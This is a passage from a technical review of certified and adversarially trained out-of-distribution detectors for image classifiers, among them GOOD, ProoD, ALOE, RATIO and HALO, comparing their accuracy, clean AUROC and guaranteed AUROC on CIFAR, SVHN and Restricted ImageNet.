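| Network | Accuracy (%) | Clean AUROC (%) | Guaranteed AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD0 | 89.8 | 92.9 | 0.0 |
| GOOD20 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 11.8 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 24.8 |
| GOOD60 | 90.2 | 88.6 | 34.9 |
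| GOOD80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
| GOOD90 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 49.6 |
| GOOD95 | 90.4 | 80.3 | 50.8 |
| GOOD100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.2 |

Accuracy shows no trend, but clean AUROC falls at every step as the guarantee rises. The largest drop comes at the last step, from 95% to 100% of outliers, which raises the guarantee by 3.4 points and lowers clean AUROC by 10.3 points. Clean AUROC is then well below the 84.3% of a network trained without outliers.

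Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this loss to images of CIFAR-10 classes that remained among the training outliers. A network trained to have low confidence on and near a dog image in the outlier set will also lose confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. Average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images was 81.0% for GOOD0, 64.1% for GOOD80 and 53.1% for GOOD95.

The loss is close to zero when the two sets barely overlap. With SVHN as the ID set and a radius of 0.03, three times as large as before, GOOD100 had an accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for outlier exposure. Its clean AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 99.7%, compared with 100.0% for outlier exposure, and its guaranteed AUROC was 98.1%.

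On MNIST, certified training even improved clean detection of near outliers. GOOD100 separated MNIST's handwritten digits from handwritten letters with a clean AUROC of 99.0%, compared with 92.7% for outlier exposure, although its training data contained no letters. It lost 0.7 points of accuracy. The improvement did not extend to attacked letters, for which the guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% at a radius of 0.3.

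### The price of a shallow network

GOOD80 was 0.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a matched outlier-exposure network, which reached 90.7%. But the matched network is shallow only because GOOD requires a shallow network. A ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues trained with outlier exposure on the same outlier collection reached 95.5%, 5.4 points more than GOOD80. Nearly all of that gap comes from the architecture and training recipe rather than the certified loss itself. The 0.6-point gap measures how the bounds affect a given network, while the 5.4-point gap measures how much accuracy a user gives up by requiring this kind of certificate.

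The gap was wider when Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD on OpenImages for the same comparison as ACET and ATOM. GOOD80 reached 87.4% accuracy and GOOD100 87.0%, compared with 94.9% for a ResNet-18 with outlier exposure. They did not train a shallow outlier-exposure network on OpenImages, so the architecture's exact share of GOOD80's 7.5-point gap is unknown, though the original results suggest that the architecture again explains most of it.

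The retrained networks also confirm that bounding the hardest outliers greatly reduces clean AUROC, with little or no gain in guaranteed AUROC. Against CIFAR-100, moving from GOOD80 to GOOD100 cut clean AUROC from 76.7% to 67.8% and raised guaranteed AUROC only from 47.1% to 48.1%. Against SVHN, clean AUROC fell from 90.8% to 62.6% and guaranteed AUROC from 43.4% to 34.9%. Guaranteed AUROC can fall even though the loss bounds more outliers, because it also depends on how confident the network is on ID images.

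GOOD failed on CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues used the code and settings that had worked for CIFAR-10 and got accuracies below 25%, compared with 77% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Other settings might have worked better, but the method has to control 10,000 differences on CIFAR-100, and its training was already fragile with the 100 on CIFAR-10.

### ProoD: certifying a separate discriminator

ProoD separates the two jobs. An ordinary classifier assigns the class, and a small discriminator estimates the probability $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ that the image is in-distribution. If the image is in-distribution, its class probabilities are the classifier's, $f_y(x)$. If it is an outlier, the known classes do not apply, so each gets $1/K$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

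$$\hat{p}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{in}}(x)\,f_y(x)+\frac{1-p_{\text{in}}(x)}{K}$$

The detection score is the largest of these combined probabilities. Whatever an attacker does to the classifier, $f_y$ cannot exceed 1. Putting 1 in its place and collecting terms gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\hat{p}(y\mid x'+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\;\overline{p}_{\text{in}}(x')$$

where $\overline{p}_{\text{in}}(x')$ is the IBP limit on the discriminator's output near the outlier. With ten classes and a limit of 0.2, the combined confidence cannot exceed 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain. The classifier needs no bounds of its own, so it can be as deep as its designer likes.

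The discriminator also cannot change the predicted class. For a given image, the formula multiplies every class probability by the same positive number and then adds the same constant, so the order of the classes does not change. If the classifier gives two classes 0.7 and 0.2 and the discriminator gives 0.5, the combined probabilities are 0.40 and 0.15. Adding a discriminator to an existing classifier therefore leaves its accuracy unchanged.

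The discriminator computes a raw output $g(x)$, and $p_{\text{in}}(x)=1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(x')})\big]$$

The first term raises the output on unaltered ID images. The second lowers $\overline{g}$, the IBP upper bound on the output around each outlier. Each image has only one such bound, however many classes the classifier has, and Meinke and colleagues found training much more stable than GOOD's. Their discriminator had five layers and took up 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for GOOD's network. Larger discriminators gave no better guarantees.

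After training the discriminator, they froze it and trained the classifier with outlier exposure, applying the loss to the combined probability. The classifier can therefore adapt to the discriminator, and its accuracy can differ slightly from that of a classifier trained alone. They also tested a simpler option, attaching the discriminator to an already trained outlier-exposure network. This left the network's accuracy unchanged by construction and its clean AUROC almost unchanged, but the guarantees were nearly always lower than with the adapted classifier. For photographs of flowers in their ImageNet experiment, for example, the guaranteed AUROC was 50.1% with separate training and 57.5% with the adapted classifier.

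The combination works because the two networks cover different cases. The classifier's output is close to uniform on an unaltered outlier, so the score is low even if the discriminator is wrong. If an attack on the outlier makes the classifier confidently wrong, only the discriminator's limit protects against a high score.

ProoD also removes the overconfidence far from the training data that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. As an input grows without limit, at least one of the non-negative values entering that layer nearly always grows too, which drives $g$ towards minus infinity and the combined probabilities towards $1/K$. They did not see this constraint harm accuracy or detection.

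### The bias shift

The discriminator's loss gives equal weight to ID images and worst-case outliers, as if half of all incoming images were outliers. Its estimates of $p_{\text{in}}$ are therefore low, which lowers the scores of many ID images. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ before training the classifier. This multiplies the odds that an image is in-distribution by $e^\Delta$, so $\Delta=3$ corresponds to expecting about 20 ID images for every outlier.

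Suppose the discriminator wrongly gives an ID image 0.1, while the classifier is 95% confident in its class. The combined score is 0.19. A clean outlier with a discriminator output of 0.5 and a classifier confidence of 0.3 scores 0.20, so the detector wrongly ranks the outlier above the ID image. With $\Delta=3$, the discriminator outputs rise to 0.69 for the ID image and 0.95 for the outlier. The combined scores become 0.69 and 0.29, so the ID image now ranks higher.

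The shift also raises the limits on attacked outliers. Suppose an ID image has a discriminator output of 0.6 and a classifier confidence of 0.7, and an outlier has a discriminator limit of 0.1. Before the shift, the ID image scores 0.46 and the outlier cannot exceed 0.19, so the pair counts towards the guarantee. After a shift of 3, the ID image scores 0.68, but the outlier's limit is 0.72, so the guarantee for this pair is lost. As $\Delta$ grows, ProoD turns into ordinary outlier exposure, with good clean detection and no guarantee. If $\Delta$ were learned in training, it would grow, because a larger $\Delta$ raises confidence on ID images.

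Meinke and colleagues trained one classifier for each whole-number shift from 0 to 6 and tested them on held-out images from the training outlier collection. Among the classifiers with a higher clean AUROC than outlier exposure, they chose the one with the highest guarantee. If none qualified, they chose the one with the highest clean AUROC. This gave a shift of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100.

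### Results

The baseline is an outlier-exposure network with the same architecture, training outliers and schedule as ProoD's classifier. Each AUROC cell gives the clean value before the slash and the value guaranteed at a radius of 0.01 after it. Near outliers are again CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 networks.

| ID set | Method | Accuracy (%) | Near outliers (%) | SVHN (%) | Classrooms (%) |
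|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 91.1 / 0.0 | 97.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | GOOD80 | 87.39 | 76.7 / 47.1 | 90.8 / 43.4 | 97.4 / 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 94.99 | 89.8 / 46.1 | 98.3 / 53.3 | 100.0 / 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Discriminator alone | – | 62.9 / 57.1 | 72.6 / 65.6 | 78.1 / 71.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.25 | 77.4 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
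| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.16 | 76.6 / 17.3 | 91.5 / 19.7 | 100.0 / 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Discriminator alone | – | 56.1 / 52.1 | 61.0 / 58.2 | 70.4 / 66.9 |

ProoD matches the accuracy of outlier exposure on both ID sets. It gains a point of clean AUROC against SVHN, and its largest loss is 1.3 points, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. That loss may not matter at a practical threshold, because FPR95 on the same images improved from 52.2% to 48.0%. When Meinke and colleagues trained each method five times on 80 Million Tiny Images, average clean AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 96.1% for outlier exposure and 96.0% for ProoD, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points for each.

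They also tested ProoD on Restricted ImageNet, which consists of full-size ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal. They used the other ImageNet images as training outliers, a ResNet-50 as the classifier, and a shift of 4.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Flowers (%) | Aircraft (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 97.10 | 96.9 / 0.0 | 99.7 / 0.0 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| ProoD | 97.25 | 96.9 / 57.5 | 99.8 / 67.4 | 99.9 / 65.7 |

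ProoD lost no accuracy or clean AUROC here, and its guarantees were higher than on CIFAR. Cars and aircraft are easy to tell from animals, but flowers are harder because some of the ID photographs show insects sitting on flowers. The experiment did not include ACET or ATOM because their adversarial training required too much compute at this image size.

### How far "almost for free" holds

The paper's title describes ProoD's robustness as "(almost) for free", and the results support this for clean performance, but the robustness is small.

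The guarantee of 46.1% against CIFAR-100 is below the 50% of a detector that gives every image the same score. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, all of ProoD's guarantees in the table are below 25%. Actual attacks lowered the AUROC almost to the guarantee, so the low values are not due to loose bounds. An attacker can make most near outliers look more in-distribution than a typical CIFAR-10 image. ProoD is still more robust on this task than the retrained CIFAR-10 versions of ATOM and ACET.

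ProoD offers almost no protection at a practical threshold, one that accepts 95% of ID images. The guaranteed FPR95 of its CIFAR-10 detector was 99.9% on CIFAR-100 images and 100% on house numbers and classrooms. Attacks again confirmed the weakness. ProoD accepted none of the unaltered classroom photographs but 98.7% of the attacked ones, and on Restricted ImageNet it accepted every attacked image of a flower, aircraft or car. The detector can guarantee that it rejects an outlier only if the upper limit on the outlier's score is below the threshold, and the bias shift raises these limits.

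On its own, ProoD's discriminator barely separates CIFAR-100 from the in-distribution data, with a clean AUROC of only 62.9%. Its guaranteed AUROC under attack is 57.1%, so an attacker can do little further damage. Adding the classifier raises clean AUROC by 26.9 points but lowers the guarantee by 11.0. ProoD therefore relies on the discriminator for its entire guarantee and gets most of its clean detection from the classifier, which an attacker can fool.

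GOOD80 lost more clean performance than ProoD but seems to have gained more robustness. Its AUROC on classrooms under attack was 93.6%, compared with 59.7% for ProoD, and it accepted 24.7% of the attacked photographs at the usual threshold. These results may overstate its advantage, because GOOD is harder to attack and its guaranteed FPR95 was 100%. But its guaranteed AUROC on classrooms was also higher, at 70.6% compared with 58.3% for ProoD.

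ProoD also covers a narrow threat, because it leaves out attacks on ID images and its radius is only 0.01. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that certified detectors cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at 8/255. ProoD's guarantees do carry over to this larger radius better than one might expect, given that its discriminator trained only at 0.01. The guarantee fell from 46.1% to 39.2% against CIFAR-100 and from 57.5% to 42.8% against flowers, though both are still too low to be of much use.

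### Adding the discriminator to a robust classifier

ProoD works with any classifier, so Meinke and colleagues also attached their CIFAR-10 discriminator, with the same shift of 3, to a public ResNet-18 that was already robust on ID images. The ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 87.35% on clean images and 58.5% under attack at 8/255. Adding the discriminator cannot change either figure, because it does not affect the predicted class. Meinke and colleagues then attacked only the outliers, at a radius of 0.01.

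| Classifier | Near outliers, clean / attacked / guaranteed (%) | SVHN, clean / attacked / guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-18 | 82.7 / 75.3 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 84.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust ResNet-18 with discriminator | 82.9 / 75.6 / 14.3 | 90.4 / 84.5 / 17.9 |

The discriminator improved clean and attacked AUROC by at most half a point on these sets, and the only loss on any test set was 0.1 points. Nearly all the robustness comes from the classifier. Its attacked AUROC on near outliers is 75.3%, compared with 46.8% for standard ProoD, but its accuracy is 7.6 points lower and its clean AUROC is about 7 points lower.

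The guarantee of 14.3% is also much lower than standard ProoD's 46.1%. The limits on outliers depend only on the discriminator and the shift, which both detectors share, so the difference must come from the ID images. The robust classifier is less confident on them, and fewer of their scores exceed the limits.

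## ALOE and RATIO: attacking both kinds of training image

ALOE (adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure) and RATIO (robustness via adversarial training on in- and out-distribution), both from 2020, train one network against attacks on both ID images and outliers, whereas ACET, ATOM and the certified detectors leave ID images unattacked in training. In tests by the developers of ALOE and RATIO, most of the lost accuracy came from attacking the ID images. Attacking the outliers too made little further difference on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy by roughly another point on CIFAR-100.

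### The shared objective

Both methods minimise the same loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{in}}}-\log f_y(x+\delta)\Big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}}H(\mathcal{U};f(x'+\delta))\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training on ID images. The second is the outlier-exposure term, computed at the worst point the attack can find near each outlier. Setting both radii to zero gives the outlier exposure loss, setting only $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ to zero gives a version of ACET, and setting $\lambda$ to zero gives adversarial training without outliers. Comparing these cases shows which part of the loss lowers clean performance.

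ALOE and RATIO differ in how they measure the size of a change to an image. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the group behind ATOM, introduced ALOE with a limit of 1/255 on the change to each pixel value, for both kinds of image. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced RATIO with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For CIFAR, this limit was 0.25 or 0.5 for ID images and 1.0 for outliers.

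A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 1/255 gives a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}/255$, or about 0.22. Every change in ALOE's training therefore lies within RATIO's smaller ID radius, and RATIO's outlier radius is more than four times 0.22. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, which exceeds all of RATIO's training radii.

### Why the two terms compete

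Minimising the first term raises the probability of the correct class throughout a ball around each ID image, and minimising the second flattens the output throughout a ball around each outlier. Where the two kinds of ball overlap, no network can do both. Suppose the same point appears equally often as an attacked truck and as an attacked outlier. With ten classes, the loss is smallest when the network gives the truck class a probability of 0.70 if $\lambda=0.5$, or 0.55 if $\lambda=1$.

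Two different photographs usually differ by much more than these radii, so their balls should rarely overlap unless the photographs are near-duplicates. Near outliers can still make training harder, because the network has to separate the two balls using features that a small change cannot erase. A pickup truck shares most of its large-scale features with CIFAR-10's trucks, and an attacker can alter much of the fine detail that might distinguish them.

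Azizmalayeri and colleagues illustrated the conflict with points in a plane. When they attacked only the ID points during training, the region the detector accepted grew outwards, though less on the side where outliers lay. When they attacked only the outliers, the boundary moved back towards the ID points on that side. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness may conflict. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found no such conflict in a similar experiment, but they had placed the regions far enough apart for a perfectly robust solution to exist.

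### ALOE at a small radius

Chen and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers and set $\lambda$ to 0.5. They also trained a version called AOE, which attacks the ID images but not the outliers. Comparing AOE with outlier exposure therefore shows the effect of attacking ID images, and comparing it with ALOE shows the effect of attacking outliers.

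In the table, accuracy under attack is measured by attacking the classifier. The AUROCs are averages over six outlier sets and use maximum softmax probability as the score, with a two-sided attack on the detector. Both attacks use ten steps at a radius of 1/255.

| ID set | Training | Accuracy, clean / attacked (%) | AUROC, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.08 / 25.38 | 91.61 / 10.34 |
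| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.59 / 28.94 | 98.54 / 25.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, no outliers | 92.97 / 84.81 | 87.23 / 66.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | AOE | 93.35 / 78.60 | 97.76 / 78.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ALOE | 93.89 / 84.02 | 98.34 / 91.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.26 / 7.29 | 71.89 / 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 74.45 / 7.84 | 87.73 / 2.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, no outliers | 70.58 / 54.58 | 71.77 / 41.34 |
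| CIFAR-100 | AOE | 72.56 / 52.96 | 84.57 / 53.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 71.62 / 55.97 | 83.72 / 61.20 |

On CIFAR-10, ALOE had 0.7 points lower accuracy and 0.2 points lower clean AUROC than outlier exposure. Attacking only the ID images lowered accuracy by 1.2 points and AUROC by 0.8. Attacking the outliers as well recovered 0.5 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of AUROC.

On CIFAR-100, attacking the ID images lowered accuracy by 1.9 points and clean AUROC by 3.2, and attacking the outliers as well lowered each by another 0.9. Chen and colleagues describe ALOE's accuracy loss as slight and put it at 3.64 points relative to the ordinary network. Relative to outlier exposure, the loss is 2.8 points. They say that ALOE keeps almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. On GTSRB, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points and clean AUROC by 0.2 relative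 to outlier exposure.

Chen and colleagues also tried a different detection score, ODIN, which rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it. With ODIN, ALOE matched outlier exposure's clean AUROC of 98.55% on CIFAR-10, but was still 4.4 points lower on CIFAR-100.

Chen and colleagues ran every experiment once, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance. As with ATOM, their CIFAR tests left out near outliers, on which detection should suffer most. Even at this small radius, ALOE gave limited protection at a practical threshold. Its FPR95 rose from 5.5% on clean images to 54.0% under attack on CIFAR-10, and from 62.0% to 92.0% on CIFAR-100.

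### ALOE at 8/255

The small radius probably explains much of why ALOE loses so little clean performance. Chen and colleagues also tested radii up to 4/255, where AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 was 75.52%, but they reported no clean results for those tests. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained ALOE and AOE at 8/255, using Food-101, a set of food photographs, as the training outliers. ALOE's average clean AUROC was then 84.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100.

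These averages are far below the original ones, only partly because of the radius. The retrained networks used photographs of food as training outliers, a much narrower set than web images of every kind, and were tested on different outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE works only when its training outliers closely represent the outliers it is later used on, which they think is rarely true. They did not train an outlier-exposure network under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much clean detection performance ALOE loses. In the 2025 comparison by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, which includes such a network, ALOE's clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers was 73.8%, compared with 90.6% for outlier exposure.

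Attacking the training outliers improved clean detection in the 8/255 tests. From AOE to ALOE, clean AUROC rose by 6.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100. AUROC under an outlier-only attack rose only from 52.7% to 53.8% on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on CIFAR-100, so the gain in clean AUROC probably has little to do with robustness to outlier attacks. Attacking food photographs may instead help by giving the network more varied outliers to learn from.

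### RATIO and adversarial training without outliers

Augustin and colleagues compared RATIO with adversarial training at two ID radii, using a ResNet-18 for SVHN and a ResNet-50 for the other ID sets. The training outliers were again 80 Million Tiny Images, except for Restricted ImageNet, which used the remaining ImageNet classes. The radii for Restricted ImageNet were seven times as large (1.75 and 3.5 for ID images, 7.0 for outliers), but its images are also seven times as wide and as high, so the average change per pixel value is the same. The table gives clean accuracy.

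| ID set | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | Adversarial, smaller radius | RATIO, smaller radius | Adversarial, larger radius | RATIO, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.15 | 96.41 | 94.00 | 93.53 | 90.79 | 91.08 |
| SVHN | 97.33 | 97.56 | 96.70 | 96.80 | 94.38 | 94.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.49 | 81.43 | 75.84 | 74.38 | 70.60 | 69.17 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.55 | 97.22 | 95.45 | 95.46 | 93.49 | 93.94 |

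Nearly all the lost accuracy comes from making the classifier robust on ID images. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone lowered accuracy by 2.2 points at the smaller radius and 5.4 at the larger one. Adding attacked outliers raised or lowered accuracy by less than half a point on every ID set except CIFAR-100, where it lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points at the smaller radius and 1.4 at the larger. RATIO's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was lower than outlier exposure's by 7.1 points at the smaller radius and 12.3 at the larger.

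ALOE had the opposite result on CIFAR-100, where it was 1.0 point more accurate than adversarial training without outliers. RATIO's much larger outlier radius may explain the difference, but the two papers also used different networks and training schedules.

On Restricted ImageNet, Augustin and colleagues noticed an unexpected drop in RATIO's clean accuracy, so they added a loss on unaltered ID images to both RATIO and adversarial training. This added loss usually raises clean accuracy but lowers robustness. Without it, the reported drops in clean accuracy would probably have been larger.

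RATIO compares better with adversarial training when the two are equally robust. Augustin and colleagues attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square Attack. Under attack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, the CIFAR-10 network trained by RATIO at radius 0.25 was 70.5% accurate, and the one adversarially trained at 0.5 was 70.4% accurate. RATIO's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher. On CIFAR-100, networks trained in the same two ways were 42.4% and 43.2% accurate under attack, and RATIO's clean accuracy was 3.8 points higher. Training on attacked outliers thus reduces the clean accuracy lost for a given level of ID robustness, even though it doesn't raise accuracy at a given training radius.

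Augustin and colleagues offer two reasons why attacking outliers makes a network more robust on ID images. First, the network learns to ignore irrelevant details around outliers, which carries over to ID images. Their CIFAR-10 version of ACET supports this explanation, because it never trained on attacked ID images but still had 52.3% accuracy under the same attack, compared with zero for outlier exposure. Second, adversarial training overfits its training images, and the outliers supply many more images around which the output should stay constant.

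They did not train a network on attacked ID images and unaltered outliers, so their results cannot separate the effect of extra images from that of attacking them. ALOE includes this comparison on CIFAR-10. Adding unaltered outliers to adversarial training lowered ID accuracy under attack from 84.8% to 78.6%, and attacking those outliers brought it back to 84.0%.

RATIO was also easier to train than ACET. Augustin and colleagues could not train a usable ACET network on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 they succeeded only with a ResNet-18. RATIO uses the same outlier term but trained without trouble on both datasets, which they attribute to its attacks on ID images.

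### RATIO's clean detection

The next table gives clean AUROC before the slash and attacked AUROC after it, for the smaller ID radius. The attack alters only the outliers, within a Euclidean radius of 1.0, using 100 steps and five random restarts. The near outliers again come from the other CIFAR set.

| ID set | Training | Near outliers (%) | SVHN (%) | Classrooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.6 / 0.0 | 96.8 / 0.0 | 95.6 / 0.0 |
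| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, no outliers | 89.1 / 31.8 | 95.3 / 40.1 | 92.5 / 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | RATIO | 91.6 / 73.0 | 96.4 / 81.1 | 98.3 / 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.1 / 0.0 | 86.8 / 0.0 | 83.1 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, no outliers | 76.0 / 18.9 | 81.0 / 20.6 | 80.4 / 21.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | RATIO | 73.2 / 28.9 | 84.5 / 42.6 | 91.7 / 59.2 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean AUROC on near outliers by 2.5 points, and RATIO recovered the full loss. RATIO also made the network far more robust to attacks on outliers. Outlier exposure had clean AUROCs of 91.4% on near outliers and 99.4% on SVHN. RATIO was no worse on near outliers but 3.0 points lower on SVHN.

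This result on near outliers depends on a weak baseline. Outlier exposure did no better on them than ordinary training, but the ResNet-18 that Meinke and colleagues trained with outliers from the same collection reached a clean AUROC of 96.1%, 4.5 points above RATIO's. The two networks differ in size and training recipe, so the gap is not a proper measure of RATIO's clean detection cost, but it suggests that RATIO does lose some clean AUROC on near outliers.

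On CIFAR-100, training on attacked outliers worsened the clean detection of near outliers. Adversarial training had already lowered clean AUROC by 5.1 points, and RATIO lowered it by another 2.8. Attacked AUROC rose, but only to 28.9%, still well below chance. Average clean AUROC over all six test sets increased from 79.4% with adversarial training to 86.9% with RATIO. Much of this increase came from images of pure noise, on which clean AUROC rose from 78.7% to 99.6%. RATIO's average was still about 5 points below the 91.9% of outlier exposure.

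RATIO's confidence on ID images also suggests that the two terms compete when outliers resemble the ID classes. Augustin and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on held-out ID images. For CIFAR-10, the gap was 14.1 points with outlier exposure and 26.1 with RATIO at the smaller radius, because both networks were underconfident. For SVHN, the gaps were only 0.5 and 1.2 points. They attribute the difference to the web images, which are much easier to tell from house numbers than from CIFAR-10 photographs. Rescaling the outputs after training removed most of the gap without changing any predicted class.

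For CIFAR-100, Augustin and colleagues altered images to raise the network's confidence in a chosen class and checked whether recognisable features of that class appeared. Most failures involved the classes girl, woman, boy and man. The researchers believe this is partly because the training outliers include many people, and RATIO lowers confidence around those images too. The test did not measure accuracy, but this conflict between classes and outliers could explain some of the accuracy that RATIO lost on CIFAR-100.

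## HALO: seven training methods compared under one setup

Chen and colleagues tested ALOE on different networks and with different attacks than Augustin and colleagues used for RATIO, so the two methods' effects on clean performance are hard to compare. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues compared seven methods under one setup. Averaged over six outlier sets, ALOE's clean AUROC was 20 points lower than that of outlier exposure. The AUROC of the method they introduced, HALO (helper-based adversarial OOD detection), was only 5 points lower, and HALO was more robust than ALOE, so most of ALOE's loss in that setup was avoidable.

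### The setup

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained each network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data. The training outliers came from TIN597, a collection of small ImageNet photographs that does not overlap with TinyImageNet. Each batch held 128 ID images and 128 outliers. Training attacks took ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a radius of 8/255, and they kept the version of each network that did best against the same attack in validation.

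The test outliers came from OpenOOD, a public benchmark that specifies the outlier sets for each ID set. For CIFAR-10, these are CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SVHN, Textures, Places365 and MNIST. Fixing the list stops developers from picking the sets on which their method does best.

Three of the seven methods are outlier exposure, ATOM and ALOE. The other four are:

- TRADES, a form of adversarial training for classifiers that uses no outliers.
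- OSAD (open-set adversarial defence), which adds layers that remove adversarial noise from the network's internal features. It was designed to work with OpenMax, a score that estimates the probability that an image belongs to none of the known classes.
- ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), which trains a discriminator on the features of an already robust classifier.
- HALO, which extends TRADES to outliers.

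ATOM and ATD have their own detection scores. For the other five methods, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used GEN, a generalised form of entropy that is more sensitive to small deviations. The test attack took 40 steps of 0.5/255 and targeted the quantity each detector relies on: output entropy for most methods, the probability of the extra outlier class for ATOM, and the discriminator's output for ATD.

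### Average losses

The table gives averages over the six outlier sets, all in per cent.

| Method | Clean AUROC | AUROC, ID images attacked | AUROC, outliers attacked | AUROC, both attacked | Clean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| ATOM | 96.7 | 9.5 | 64.6 | 0.5 | 15.4 |
| TRADES | 72.0 | 57.6 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 67.0 |
| ALOE | 76.5 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 35.9 | 61.2 |
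| OSAD | 79.1 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 39.6 | 54.0 |
| ATD | 88.0 | 66.1 | 72.3 | 48.9 | 38.1 |
| HALO | 91.1 | 77.8 | 79.6 | 61.8 | 35.8 |

ALOE and HALO use the same architecture, training outliers and schedule as the outlier-exposure network, so their losses of 20.1 and 5.4 points are clean costs in the strict sense. TRADES and OSAD do not learn from outliers, so their gaps of 24.5 and 17.5 points are not strict clean costs.

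ATOM again loses no clean performance but has little robustness. It fails completely when the attacker alters ID images, a kind of attack its training does not include. Its 64.6% under the outlier-only attack may also be too high, given how far Meinke and colleagues reduced its scores.

HALO is the only method whose average stays above 50% under the two-sided attack. ATD comes second, but only because it scores 95.5% on MNIST. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's unstable training overfitted it to this simple set. On the other five sets, ATD averages 39.6% under this attack, below TRADES at 48.6% and HALO at 58.8%. They report HALO's lead as 5.44 points, not the 12.9 points between the six-set averages of HALO and ATD, because they compare HALO with the best other robust method on each set separately.

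AUROC understates how much HALO worsens clean detection at a practical threshold. Average FPR95 on unattacked images more than doubles, from 14.4% with outlier exposure to 35.8% with HALO. With ALOE, it is 61.2%.

### TRADES

HALO's loss starts from a way of dividing a classifier's errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

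$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across.

They give an example in which reducing either natural error or boundary error must increase the other. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the interval is cut into pieces of length $\epsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that learns the pieces exactly has no natural error, but an attacker who can move any point by $\epsilon$ can always reach a piece of the other class, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same class has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, because no attack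 changes its answer. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the accurate classifier.

Neither part can be minimised directly, since both count mistakes and a count has no useful gradient. For two-class problems, Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the robust error that uses smooth losses instead, and showed that no tighter limit holds for every distribution and classifier. With more classes, the resulting training loss is

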